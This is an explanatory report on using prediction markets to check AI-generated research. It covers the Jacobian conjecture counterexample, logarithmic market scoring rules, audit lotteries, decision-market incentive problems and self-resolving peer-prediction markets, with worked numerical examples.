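# Can prediction markets verify AI-generated research solutions?

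## What has to be checked, and how a prediction market works

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so observers can read the price as the traders' estimate of the event's probability. Polymarket and Kalshi, the best-known commercial sites, take bets on elections, disease outbreaks and AI progress, though researchers question their accuracy, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*.

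Some economists and computer scientists want to use prediction markets to judge research, such as whether a proof is correct or whether an experiment would give the same result if repeated. These questions have become more pressing because AI systems produce proofs, experimental findings and proposals in large numbers. Ideas used to be scarce, but according to Imperial College London's *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, what is scarce now is the ability to tell which ideas deserve trust. In this report, a research solution is anything offered as the answer to a research question, including proofs, counterexamples, findings and proposals. Some of these are much harder to check than others.

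One of the easiest to check dates from July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that take a point such as (x, y, z) and return another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The derivatives of such a map give its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches or crushes space near each point. According to the conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its general form in 1939, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then some other polynomial map reverses the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule. He had found it with Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full:

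F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The check has two parts. The first is a short calculation, done in Mathematica in *Jacobian conjecture solution*, which gives a determinant of −2 at every point. The second is to substitute the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) into the map and confirm that it sends all three to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the first coordinate is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The same substitution gives 0 for the other two coordinates. An inverse would have to send one point back to three places, so there is no inverse, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged extends the counterexample to every higher dimension, as *On the Density of Polynomial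 Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) notes. The two-dimensional case remains open.

Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find the map. He counts 1,329 non-constant coefficients that could appear in the determinant of a degree-seven map, and all of them have to be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so three such polynomials have only 360.

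### From substitution to trial in use

Few solutions are short enough to fit in a social media post and simple enough to check with school arithmetic. Machine-checked proofs are the next easiest to check. A mathematician or an AI system writes the argument in a language such as Lean or Isabelle, and a program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, did this in Isabelle for Alpöge's map within about a day of his post. They also proved that the expressions entered as derivatives are the map's derivatives. That step matters because the program checks only what its user typed in, so it would also accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem. Length is not a great obstacle. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced later in 2026 runs to 17 million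 lines of Lean, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*.

Most mathematical proofs are still informal, written in prose and formulas for expert readers. They skip steps the author thinks a reader can fill in, and errors survive in those skipped steps. For example, Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both eminent twentieth-century mathematicians, each claimed to have proved the Jacobian conjecture, but other mathematicians later found subtle errors in their arguments.

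Long solutions written by AI systems raise the same difficulty in greater volume. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, with experts' notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. They then asked language models to judge the solutions and, for most of the material, scored the models separately on whether the verdict was right and whether they had found the error the experts found. A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, as in one part of the collection, which consists of arguments that correctly call a program right or wrong but misidentify what is wrong with it. A referee, human or machine, who says only that a solution is flawed can therefore be right by luck, so this verdict is weaker evidence than one that points to the faulty step.

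Careful reading of an experimental study can expose a bad design but cannot show that the effect is real. The natural check is to run the experiment again. *Prediction Markets for Science* proposes a market on whether a finding was a fluke or would recur in another experiment conducted the same way. A repeat is only one more piece of evidence, because a real effect can fail to show in a small sample and a spurious one can turn up twice. Somebody also has to decide beforehand whether an effect in the same direction counts as the same result or its size must match as well.

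The hardest proposals to check are those whose merit appears only in use, such as a policy, a research programme, or a method for controlling a future AI system. The trial may be years away, or the conditions for it may never arise. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) includes policy effectiveness and the quality of competing artifacts in a large class of questions whose answers depend on judgement and interpretation. These questions have no set date on which they resolve, and two competent people may still disagree after seeing all the same facts.

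### Verifying and estimating

Verifying a solution means establishing that it is correct, while estimating means judging how likely it is to be correct. A reasonable estimate can give a false claim a high probability. Before July 2026, there was a fair amount of evidence for the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians had proved it under various restrictions, and computation had confirmed the two-dimensional version for polynomials up to degree 100. A forecaster could sensibly have given the general conjecture a high probability based on this evidence, but that probability would have reflected the forecaster's ignorance, since the conjecture was false all along.

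The difference matters even when the estimates are excellent. Suppose that 95 in 100 of the solutions a market prices at 0.95 are correct. Someone who relies on a hundred of them will rely on about five that are wrong, and can't tell from the price which ones they are. If a new theorem needs ten of them at once, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.6. Mathematicians build long chains of results like this, which is one reason they ask for proof. An estimate is still useful to someone who has fifty AI-written proofs and time to read only three carefully.

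### Contracts, prices and settlement

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a proof is correct trades at $0.60. A trader who thinks the proof has an 80 per cent chance of being correct expects to get back 80 cents on a contract that costs 60, so she buys. A trader who puts the chance at 40 per cent sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until nobody thinks the price is wrong enough to stake more money. The economist Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, treats the resulting price as a consensus estimate and points out that the people running the market don't need to know in advance who the experts are. Traders choose the questions they think they are well informed about, and those who overrate their knowledge lose money.

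Settlement is the decision about which contracts pay, together with the rule for making it. An election market can use the official result. A market on a proof might use the verdict of three referees, a journal's acceptance, or a successful check in Lean before a given date. Settlement is separate from the ground truth, which is whether the proof is correct. If three referees overlook a gap and accept a wrong proof, the contracts that bet on it being correct still pay.

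Simple markets like this work poorly for specialised questions. Hanson describes a case in which one person knows something about an event and all the others are aware that they know nothing about it. No one will bet against her, so she can't trade and the price never reflects her information. A technical lemma that only four people in the world can follow creates roughly the same situation. Hanson adds that rational traders with nothing to hedge have little reason to bet against one another anyway, since one can gain only if another loses.

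A scoring rule is an older way to get information from a single person. It pays a forecaster by comparing the probability she stated with what then happened. A rule that pays her, in dollars, the probability she gave to whatever occurred would reward exaggeration. If she believes 0.8 and says 0.8, she expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but if she says 1, she expects 0.80. A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting gives the highest expected payment. Glenn Brier's 1950 rule, which penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), is proper. Under it, a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, and lower is better. In *Can LLM Prediction Markets Separate Novel Research from Noise?*, Takagi reports a score of 0.177 for a market of five language-model agents that judged 17 claims from an automated research agent. That is better than always saying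 0.5, though 17 claims is a very small sample.

I. J. Good's 1952 rule is also proper. It pays a + b ln(r), where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and a and b are constants. Scoring rules don't provide a way to combine several people's forecasts into one.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Hanson's answer was to let many people share one scoring rule in turn. The market always shows a current probability. Anyone may replace it with another, on condition that she takes the score for her own number and pays out the score for the number she replaced. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, works this out for Good's logarithmic rule. If a trader moves the price from p to r, the constant a cancels and what remains is:

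- b ln(r/p) if the answer is yes
- b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if the answer is no

Let b be 100 dollars, and suppose a trader moves the price of our proof from 0.6 to 0.8. If the contracts settle as yes, she gains 100 ln(0.8/0.6), about 28.8 dollars. If they settle as no, her payoff is 100 ln(0.2/0.4), a loss of about 69.3 dollars. She has to deposit that 69.3 dollars beforehand to cover the possible loss.

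The same transaction can be carried out by buying contracts from a program called a market maker, which sells at the current price and raises it a little with each tiny sale. To raise the price from 0.6 to 0.8, she buys about 98 contracts for about 69.3 dollars, an average of 0.71 each. If the contracts pay out, she collects about 98 dollars, for a profit of 28.8 dollars. The program is always available, so the lone expert on the obscure lemma doesn't need another person to trade with.

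How far should she push? Say that she believes the answer is yes with probability 0.8, and that she finds the price at 0.6.

| New price | Result if yes | Result if no | Her expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +15.4 | −28.8 | +6.6 |
| 0.80 | +28.8 | −69.3 | +9.2 |
| 0.90 | +40.5 | −138.6 | +4.7 |
| 0.95 | +46.0 | −207.9 | −4.8 |

She does best by stopping at 0.8, her own belief, and the same rule holds for any belief and any starting price. If she believes the probability is q, her expected profit from moving the price from p to r is b[q ln(r/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))], and its rate of change as r rises is b(q − r)/(r(1 − r)). That rate is positive while r is below q and negative once r is above it, so her expected profit peaks at r = q. Each contract she buys is worth more to her than it costs only while the price is below 0.8. The argument assumes that she cares only about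 her expected winnings in this market. A cautious trader will stop short of her belief, and one who profits in some other way from a high price may go past it.

A sponsor pays the winnings because she wants the information. Her bill depends on the first and last prices, not on the number of traders. If a second trader moves the price from 0.8 to 0.9 and the answer is yes, he gains 100 ln(0.9/0.8), about 11.8 dollars. Together the two traders have gained 40.5 dollars, the same as one trader would have gained by moving the price straight from 0.6 to 0.9. A sponsor who opens at 0.5 with the liquidity parameter b set to 100 can therefore lose at most 100 ln 2, or 69.3 dollars. With b at 1,000, every figure in the table is ten times larger. A trader must then risk more to move the price by the same amount but earns more from careful study, and the sponsor can lose up to 693 dollars.

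### What "yes" refers to

The trader's q is her probability that the contracts will settle as yes. In Hanson's setting this equals her probability that the event is real, because he assumes that people can someday verify the answer "with little controversy". For a research solution the two probabilities may differ, and people disagree about how markets on research should deal with the difference.

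Followers of Hanson would use prediction markets only for questions that can be checked later. A replication, a machine check or a thorough expert audit settles the contracts, and the price gives an early estimate of how that check will come out. Not every solution needs to be checked. If the sponsor picks solutions to audit at random after trading closes and refunds the bets on the rest, traders have reason to price all of them carefully.

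Others think a market can work without such a check. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) pay each trader according to how well her forecast matches that of a reference agent. This agent is a trader with access to more information than she had, and the agent's forecast stands in for the ground truth. Hossain and colleagues object that settlement then depends on what traders believe about each other's beliefs. They propose that traders submit evidence others can inspect, and that the accumulated evidence determines which contracts pay.

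Sceptics reply that a market can only forecast a judgement. Whoever settles the contracts decides who wins money, so well-informed traders will try to predict that person's verdict, mistakes included. A reliable judge has therefore done the verifying, and even a perfect forecast of an unreliable judge's verdict is wrong wherever the judge is. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) makes a harsher objection to markets that settle on their own forecasts, calling such a market "a bubble without a fundamental value". It also rejects as evidence an apparent success, a market on replications whose organisers paid traders at the final prices because the replications were running late. Those traders had placed their bets believing that real results would settle them.

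## The case for markets settled by a later check

*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) makes an early and detailed case for betting on research. Hanson complained that universities and funders reward academics for telling a good story more than for being right. Reviewers who recommend a paper or a grant lose nothing if the work later fails. He proposed a market in "idea futures", where people would bet on how a current scientific controversy will turn out and journalists would quote the odds as the scientific consensus. He had human scientists in mind, but most of his reasons also apply to work written by AI systems.

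In such a market, someone who finds an error that nobody else has noticed can make money from it. Suppose a proof trades at 0.90 and a reader finds a gap that she is sure is fatal. She can buy contracts for about 10 cents each that pay $1 if the proof is wrong. Hanson gives a hypothetical example about the mass of the neutrino, a very light particle. A foundation subsidises a market on whether the mass exceeds a certain value, and traders put the chance at about 5 per cent. A laboratory works out that it could measure the mass for about $300,000, with two researchers over three years. When it gets its result, the price is 4 per cent, but the result implies a chance of 0.1 per cent at most. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass, which moves the price to 2.5 per cent, and only then publishes. As other scientists gradually accept the result, the price falls to 0.7 per cent, and the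 laboratory sells its bets and comes away with $400,000.

The laboratory can collect early only by convincing other people, so it has a reason to publish what it knows. *Prediction Markets for Science* describes a 2009 experiment by Almenberg and colleagues that supports this claim. They compared markets where all traders had the same information with markets where some traders knew more than others. When the extra information was going to become public later, prices were as accurate as in the markets with equal information, and the better-informed traders still made a profit.

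Traders also need no credentials. Hanson quotes a challenge from about 1651 by chemical physicians, whom the established physicians kept out of the medical schools. They offered to divide several hundred patients between the two sides by lot, count the funerals, and stake 300 florins on the result. Hanson also considers Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists took it seriously. With a market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4. His opponents would then have had to accept that he had at least a 20 per cent chance of being right, or put up money to lower the price. In a market on AI-written research, both the person who prompted the model and the trader who spots a flaw in the proof can be unknown.

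Anyone deciding whether to build on a result can look at the market price long before the final check. Hanson imagined a body of geologists judging Wegener's claim after a century, but traders would not have to wait for them, just as a fifty-year-old who buys a forty-year bond can sell it at any time. Hanson admits that long waits weaken the market because less information arrives each year. A trader who is right may then earn little more than she would by investing elsewhere, and a stubborn trader may keep the price wrong until the others give up.

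A sponsor can direct traders' attention to the questions she cares about by subsidising markets in them. After *Social Epistemology* published a version of the paper, *Could gambling save science?* (1995), one critic doubted that markets in such narrow questions could operate profitably. Hanson answered in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995) that a single informed trader is enough if a sponsor funds a market maker. He calls the market maker's money an "information prize" that can be split among everyone who moves the price towards the final verdict. A sponsor who gives out grants has to select reviewers and monitor the researchers. One who subsidises a market still needs someone to judge the result, but she doesn't need to know who is good at the work or which problems are currently solvable, and she keeps her money if nobody trades. Hanson was confident that such prizes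 would sometimes lead to useful research. He called it an open question whether they'd be cheaper than other kinds of funding once the cost of wording and judging the questions is included.

All of this depends on someone eventually judging the claim. Hanson replies that every way of rewarding research needs a judge of quality, and that subjects that are hard to bet on are also hard to peer review. He expects opinion on most factual questions to converge if a detached group studies them for long enough, and he would settle bets by that opinion, whether or not it is true. To keep judges careful, he would have them bet that a later, better-funded panel will uphold their verdict. He suggested starting with a field like number theory, where bets are easy to settle, though he noted that existing institutions already work better in such fields. The advantage of those institutions shrinks if AI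 systems write more number theory than referees can read.

Others took up the proposal. According to Marginal Revolution's *gambling can save science* (2015), a conversation in a bar about Hanson's paper led the economist Anna Dreber to run markets on which psychology findings would replicate. A forum post, *Are mathematicians just not trying hard enough?*, proposes trading shares in mathematical propositions and credits a similar scheme to the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. The post's author objects that a prize for a famous theorem goes entirely to whoever completes the proof, so nobody has a reason to publish the difficult intermediate steps. Takagi applies the idea to AI-generated research, arguing that peer review is too slow for an agent that makes dozens of claims per run, and that a reviewing model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the claims.

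### Auditing a few solutions chosen by lot

Thorough checks are expensive, so most sponsors can afford only a few. Hanson proposed an "audit lottery" to deal with this. Suppose traders have staked $10 in total, the judge charges $5, and judging may use at most 10 per cent of the stakes. The judge's fee then requires a pot of $50, so the organisers gamble the $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If they win, every contract is worth five times as much, and the judge takes her fee and gives a verdict. If they lose, all the contracts become worthless and nobody judges the question.

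A gentler version returns the money staked on whatever the sponsor does not check. It works as follows:

1. The sponsor announces the batch of solutions, the number of audits, and what a solution must do to pass one.
2. She opens a market on every solution. Each contract pays $1 if the solution passes its audit.
3. Trading closes.
4. She draws the solutions to be audited by lot, in a way that the traders can verify. Every solution has the same chance, whatever its price.
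5. Experts audit the solutions she has drawn, preferably without seeing the prices, and the contracts on those solutions pay according to the verdicts.
6. She cancels all trades on the remaining solutions and refunds the money.

Take again the trader who believes that a proof is 80 per cent likely to be correct and finds the price at 0.60, with the liquidity parameter b at 100 dollars. If the sponsor were certain to check the proof, the trader's best move would be to raise the price to 0.80, for an expected profit of 9.2 dollars. If the sponsor audits one solution in twenty, the expected profit from each possible price falls to a twentieth, so 0.80 is still her best choice. The same holds for any other chance of an audit, provided that her trades can't affect that chance. She can't tell which solutions the sponsor will draw, so this reasoning applies to every solution in the batch. The draw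 also doesn't depend on which solutions are correct. The price therefore estimates the chance that a solution would pass an audit, even if it never gets one.

The trader's expected earnings fall to 46 cents, which may not pay for a careful reading. A sponsor can restore them by making b twenty times as large, but traders must then deposit twenty times as much. The winning contracts in Hanson's lottery grow for the same reason, and he says the main limit on the method is people's dislike of risk.

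A small number of audits can give traders a reason to be careful without telling the sponsor much about whether they were. Imagine 200 AI-written manuscripts, all priced at 0.90, and enough money for ten audits. The prices may be right, so that each manuscript has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, or the traders may be too optimistic and the true figure may be 80 per cent. Assuming that the audits make no mistakes and that the manuscripts' errors are independent, the possible results have these probabilities:

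| Result of ten audits | If 90 per cent are correct | If 80 per cent are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All ten pass | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Nine pass | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Eight or fewer pass | 0.26 | 0.62 |

Even ten passes out of ten audits are only about three times as likely if the prices are accurate as if they understate the number of wrong manuscripts by half. Nine passes barely distinguish the two cases. With 100 audits, the sponsor could expect about 90 passes in the first case and 80 in the second, give or take three or four, and could usually tell them apart, but she would have checked half the batch. She could check a smaller share of each batch by combining ten audits from each of ten batches this size. That works only if the traders and the AI systems stay much the same across those batches. New models arrive every few months, so a record built on one system's manuscripts may be a poor guide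 to the next system's.

### When the price decides what gets checked

Choosing solutions to audit at random uses some audits on solutions that nobody doubts. A sponsor may therefore want to choose by market price instead, although this can distort the prices. Takagi suggests one such workflow, in which claims with a high consensus probability count as confirmed and claims that turn out better than forecasters expected are investigated more closely.

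Suppose a sponsor wants to publish the best solutions, and so audits only those that close at 0.70 or above and refunds the bets on the others. One manuscript is trading at 0.80, with b at 100 dollars. The last trader to act has found a problem in it and thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of being correct. If she moves the price to 0.40, the sponsor will not audit the manuscript and she will only get her money back. If she stops at 0.70, the audit will go ahead and she can expect to make about 19 dollars. She therefore stops at 0.70, and the market closes far above the best-informed trader's estimate of 0.40.

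Economists have studied the same problem in decision markets, where prices determine what somebody does. Hanson proposed these in 1999, with one market for each option and all bets cancelled on the options not taken. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. Current prices give developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance, while an expert believes the right figures are 70 and 80. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because B's price already matched her belief. But if she drives B's price below 70, the manager hires A, the bets on B are cancelled, and she collects her reward for correcting A's price. A later article by Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision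 Making*, works through a similar choice between solar and wind energy, in which the expert expects a score of 2/9 from lying and zero from honesty.

Chen and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make honesty the single best strategy for every possible belief unless each option has some chance of being chosen, however poor its forecast. When that condition holds, they divide the usual score by the probability that the chosen option had of being picked. An option chosen with probability d then pays 1/d times the usual score, so the probability cancels out and a trader's expected reward for each forecast is the same however she influences the choice. A uniform lottery over solutions needs no correction, because traders can't change the odds of an audit. The proof applies to traders who consider only the current trade and have no other stake in the decision. Someone who plans to trade again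 may still mislead the others first and profit from their mistakes later.

A sponsor could therefore let prices guide her audits to some extent, for instance by giving the solutions that interest her a 50 per cent chance of an audit and all the others a 1 per cent chance. She would have to multiply the payments on the others by 100. With b at 100 dollars and an opening price of 0.5, the most she can lose on each of these others rises from 69.3 dollars to about 6,931, and the traders' possible losses grow by the same factor. As the smallest audit probability approaches zero, the sponsor's possible loss grows without limit.

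In most decisions, choosing at random risks a worse outcome. The natural rule is to take whichever option has the highest predicted chance of success, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) calls the MAX rule. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects that a random rule sometimes forces the decision maker to take an option that the experts consider worse, and suggests having the experts forecast a proxy so that she can choose without a lottery. This objection is much weaker for audits, because auditing an uninteresting manuscript wastes only the experts' time, while a manager who hires a developer at random may be stuck with the wrong one.

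*AI Safety Research Futarchy*, a scheme that uses such markets to choose AI safety projects, decided against lotteries. It argued that the distortions should not arise because its options are similar in kind and the projects' mentors trade in the markets. Similarity alone can't prevent them, since the two developers in the hiring example are also similar in kind. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real-world decisions with such markets as generally "a hard problem".

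### Forecasting what an evaluator would conclude

Some solutions, especially proposals and research programmes, have no test that all experts would accept as an audit. A sponsor can instead name a trusted evaluator and let traders forecast what she would conclude after a thorough study. She studies a few of the solutions, chosen at random, and her conclusions settle the bets on those. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a market on which pregnancy intervention he will rate as most promising after studying the research in depth.

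The pseudonymous forum writer tailcalled opened a market of this kind on Wentworth's research into "natural abstractions", the idea that any method of thinking will converge on the same simple concepts for describing the world. Traders bet on whether tailcalled would judge, by 20 October 2026, that the work had produced something important. To settle the market, tailcalled promised to look for important results after four years and probably to ask respected researchers for advice, possibly including Wentworth. Traders at one point gave a yes a 27 per cent chance. That number is a forecast of one person's opinion, so a trader who knows whom tailcalled respects has an advantage over one who knows only the research.

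Gooen, Goldhaber and Lagerros, in *Part 2 amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, tested the method on historical claims. Their evaluator, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for spot-checking books, picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the industrial revolution, and added one about the book's overall reliability. She spent three minutes on an initial estimate for each. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. They didn't know which claims she would draw at random to check, so they had a reason to work on all of them. The organisers paid them for doing better than the group's combined forecast. The experiment tested random checking and forecasting an evaluator's conclusions, but it didn't test market prices because the forecasters did not trade contracts.

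Van Nostrand drew eight claims at random and researched them for six hours in total. Before judging, she read the forecasters' sources and models, from which the organisers had removed all predictions and opinions. Afterwards she could see the forecasts and revise her answers, but she never did.

The organisers recruited nineteen forecasters, largely from people already interested in forecasting. The average of their predictions had a mean logarithmic score of about −0.5, where zero is perfect, which is roughly what a person scores by giving 70 per cent to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates and a second group, recruited from an online platform for paid piecework, both scored about −4, comparable to giving 5 per cent to something that happens.

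Gooen and colleagues estimate that a combined forecast from the nineteen cost 20 per cent more per question than asking Van Nostrand to research it directly. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, so a smaller group might have cost far less. They also expect that the same evaluator could judge only ten claims and still support forecasts on 100, though the reward for each judged claim would have to rise in proportion.

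The organisers call the project an exploration rather than a controlled experiment. They added the second group after seeing the first group's results, gave it different incentives, and doubled the first group's payments because the original scoring was too harsh. For most of the forecasting period, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped. The forecasters also supplied some of the evidence that Van Nostrand used, which may have brought her conclusions closer to their predictions. To test her reliability, she spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others a week later. Her answers hardly changed, so she was consistent, but an economic historian might still have disagreed with her.

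## Markets that pay traders by each other's forecasts

Audit lotteries and trusted evaluators need someone to eventually judge at least a few solutions. But some policy proposals can never be judged, and some long proofs would take too much time or money to check. Several economists and computer scientists argue that a sponsor can still get honest estimates in such cases by paying people according to how their answers compare with other people's.

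The simplest scheme rewards identical answers. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two strangers looked at the same image and scored points if they typed the same label. Niklas Lehmann's review of more than 25 such schemes, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that this can reward players for giving the answer they expect from others, even when they know a better one. For example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably can't tell one lynx from another. Similarly, a mathematician who alone can see the gap in a proof earns more by reporting what the other readers will see.

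Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, relies on the fact that a person's own impression is evidence about other people's impressions. Suppose half the proofs in a batch are correct and each reader independently forms the right impression 70 per cent of the time. If a reader's impression is favourable, the chance that a second reader's is too is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. If the first reader's impression is unfavourable, the chance that the second reader's is favourable is 0.42. The sponsor asks the first reader only for a verdict, converts it into the corresponding probability, and scores that forecast against the second reader's verdict. If the sponsor pays 100 dollars plus 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second reader's verdict, an honest reader expects 32.0 dollars and a dishonest one 26.8.

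This works only if the second reader is honest too. If both readers call every proof correct, each collects 45.5 dollars without reading anything. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, online workers played a simple peer prediction game over many rounds and soon settled on dishonest answers that paid more. A comparison group on fixed pay reported more truthfully. Lehmann adds that the game favoured fixed pay because honesty took no effort.

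Drazen Prelec's 2004 Bayesian truth serum asks each person for her own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The sponsor no longer needs to know the prior, which is the probability that people gave to the answer before they received any private information. Most experiments on the truth serum simply told participants that honesty would earn them the most. Participants did become more honest, but Lehmann points out that this is evidence for the effect of the reassurance and has little bearing on whether the formula works.

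### From peer prediction to a market

Srinivasan and colleagues combine peer prediction with a market in which traders report one after another. For a proof, it would run as follows:

1. The sponsor posts an opening forecast, such as 0.5.
2. A trader arrives, looks at all the forecasts so far, adds what she knows from her own reading, and states a new forecast. Each trader does this once.
3. After every forecast, the market stops with a small probability, α. Otherwise the next trader arrives.
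4. When the market stops, the last trader becomes the reference agent.
5. The sponsor pays the last k traders a flat fee and pays everyone else by a formula.

Let p be the forecast that a trader finds, s the one she states, and f the final forecast. She receives

b[f ln(s/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))]

where b is the liquidity parameter. This is Hanson's logarithmic rule with the final forecast in place of the outcome. If f were exactly 1 or 0, the payment would be the same as in a market that learned the answer. The sponsor can also sell contracts through a market maker, as in an ordinary market, and pay f dollars on each one at the end. A contract that the proof is correct would then pay 92.7 cents if the last forecast was 0.927.

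In the same batch of proofs, the prior is 0.5 and each trader's impression is right 70 per cent of the time. The first trader has a favourable impression and moves the forecast to 0.70. A second trader with a favourable impression moves it to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845, and a third moves it to 0.927. Traders can infer each earlier trader's impression from the change that trader made, so the latest forecast reflects everything they have all learned so far.

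If everyone is honest, the first trader expects the forecast to end at 0.70 on average, because 0.70 is her best estimate. With b at 100 dollars, her expected payment is 100[0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5)], or about 8.2 dollars. She would expect the same amount from a market that settled according to the truth.

She could instead pretend that her impression was unfavourable and state 0.30. Later traders would believe her, which would pull the final forecast towards her lie, but they would also have their own impressions. The table shows her expected payoff in dollars, and that of a third trader who sees a forecast of 0.845, also has a favourable impression, and considers stating 0.70.

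| Impressions still to come | First trader lies (0.30) | Third trader lies (0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| 5 | −8.4 | −2.8 |
| Any number, if she is honest | +8.2 | +3.1 |

The first trader never gains by lying, but the third does if only one person trades after her. This is because the formula pays more for a large correction than for a small one, and she can move the last trader's forecast most of the way toward her own. If at least two people trade after her, she earns more by being honest. The sponsor therefore pays the last k traders a flat fee, regardless of what they report. No trader knows when the market will stop, so she can't tell in advance whether she will get the flat fee.

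Srinivasan and colleagues give a more extreme example. One trader's information will lead her to an estimate of either 0.49 or 0.99, and the only trader after her knows almost nothing. If her true estimate is 0.49, reporting it earns her about 2 cents under the formula above, while reporting 0.99 earns her about 64 dollars.

The main theorem concerns a market in which the reference agent has seen at least k pieces of independent information that the trader lacks. If a trader expects everyone else to be honest, she can expect to gain at most a small amount ε by lying, so honest reporting is an approximate equilibrium. The sponsor can make ε as small as she likes by increasing k, and if k is large enough, honesty is the trader's single best choice. If each piece of information is right 70 per cent of the time, the upper limit on how far a lie can shift the expected final forecast falls by about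 8 per cent with each additional piece.

The number of later traders needed rises steeply when the forecast is close to 0 or 1. After six favourable impressions in a row, the forecast is 0.994. If the next trader also has a favourable impression and six more people will trade afterwards, that trader can expect to earn about 20 cents by lying and 13 cents by being honest. Srinivasan and colleagues see little practical need to ask for forecasts when the answer is already nearly certain. That is reasonable for most policy questions, but the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 matters a great deal to someone who wants to build on a proof.

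The sponsor sets α to 1 divided by the sum of k and the average number of traders she wants to pay by the formula. If she wants twenty and k is six, α is 1/26, and each trader has about a 21 per cent chance of getting only the flat fee. The formula payments have the same maximum cost as an ordinary market with the same b and opening forecast. That limit depends on using the same reference agent for everybody. If each trader's reference agent is the trader a fixed number of places later, traders can alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1 and earn unlimited sums.

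### The assumptions behind the theorem

The traders must share a prior, and each must know that the others share it. Otherwise they can't work out what an earlier trader saw from the forecast she stated. In the example, everyone knows that half the proofs in the batch are correct. Traders who face the first manuscripts from a new AI system might reasonably start at 0.2 or at 0.8, and they would then interpret a jump to 0.70 differently. Lehmann notes that in published data from forecasting studies, people often start from very different priors.

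The traders' signals, or private information, must also be independent given the truth. If the proof is correct, one reader's mistake must not make the next reader's mistake more likely. Suppose three traders all rely on the same blog post, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Each believes she is adding something new, so the forecast climbs to 0.927 on evidence that supports only 0.70. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the standard proofs of honesty for ordinary prediction markets use the same assumption. But an ordinary market settles on the truth, so a trader who notices the double counting can profit by betting against it. In a self-resolving market, she profits only if the last trader has noticed it too.

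Every signal has to carry some information, and no signal may settle the question outright. The second condition fits impressions well but excludes some of the most valuable things a reader of a proof can find. Suppose a proof stands at 0.90 and a trader discovers a fatal gap, so she states 0.02. In a market that settles on an audit, she makes about 228 dollars when the auditors confirm the gap. In a self-resolving market, later traders see only her number. The model has no signal that strong, and the theorem allows them to ignore a forecast that no possible signal could explain. If they ignore hers and the market ends at 0.85, she loses about 289 dollars even though she was right. To avoid this, she has to convince the others, for instance by publishing the gap, but the market gives her no way to do so. Hossain and colleagues would let her submit the gap as evidence.

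The market also needs enough informed traders, since each must be followed by at least k others who know something she doesn't. There will never be enough for a lemma that only four people in the world can understand. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a sponsor with k people she trusts could place them last, but for a specialised proof she might as well ask them directly.

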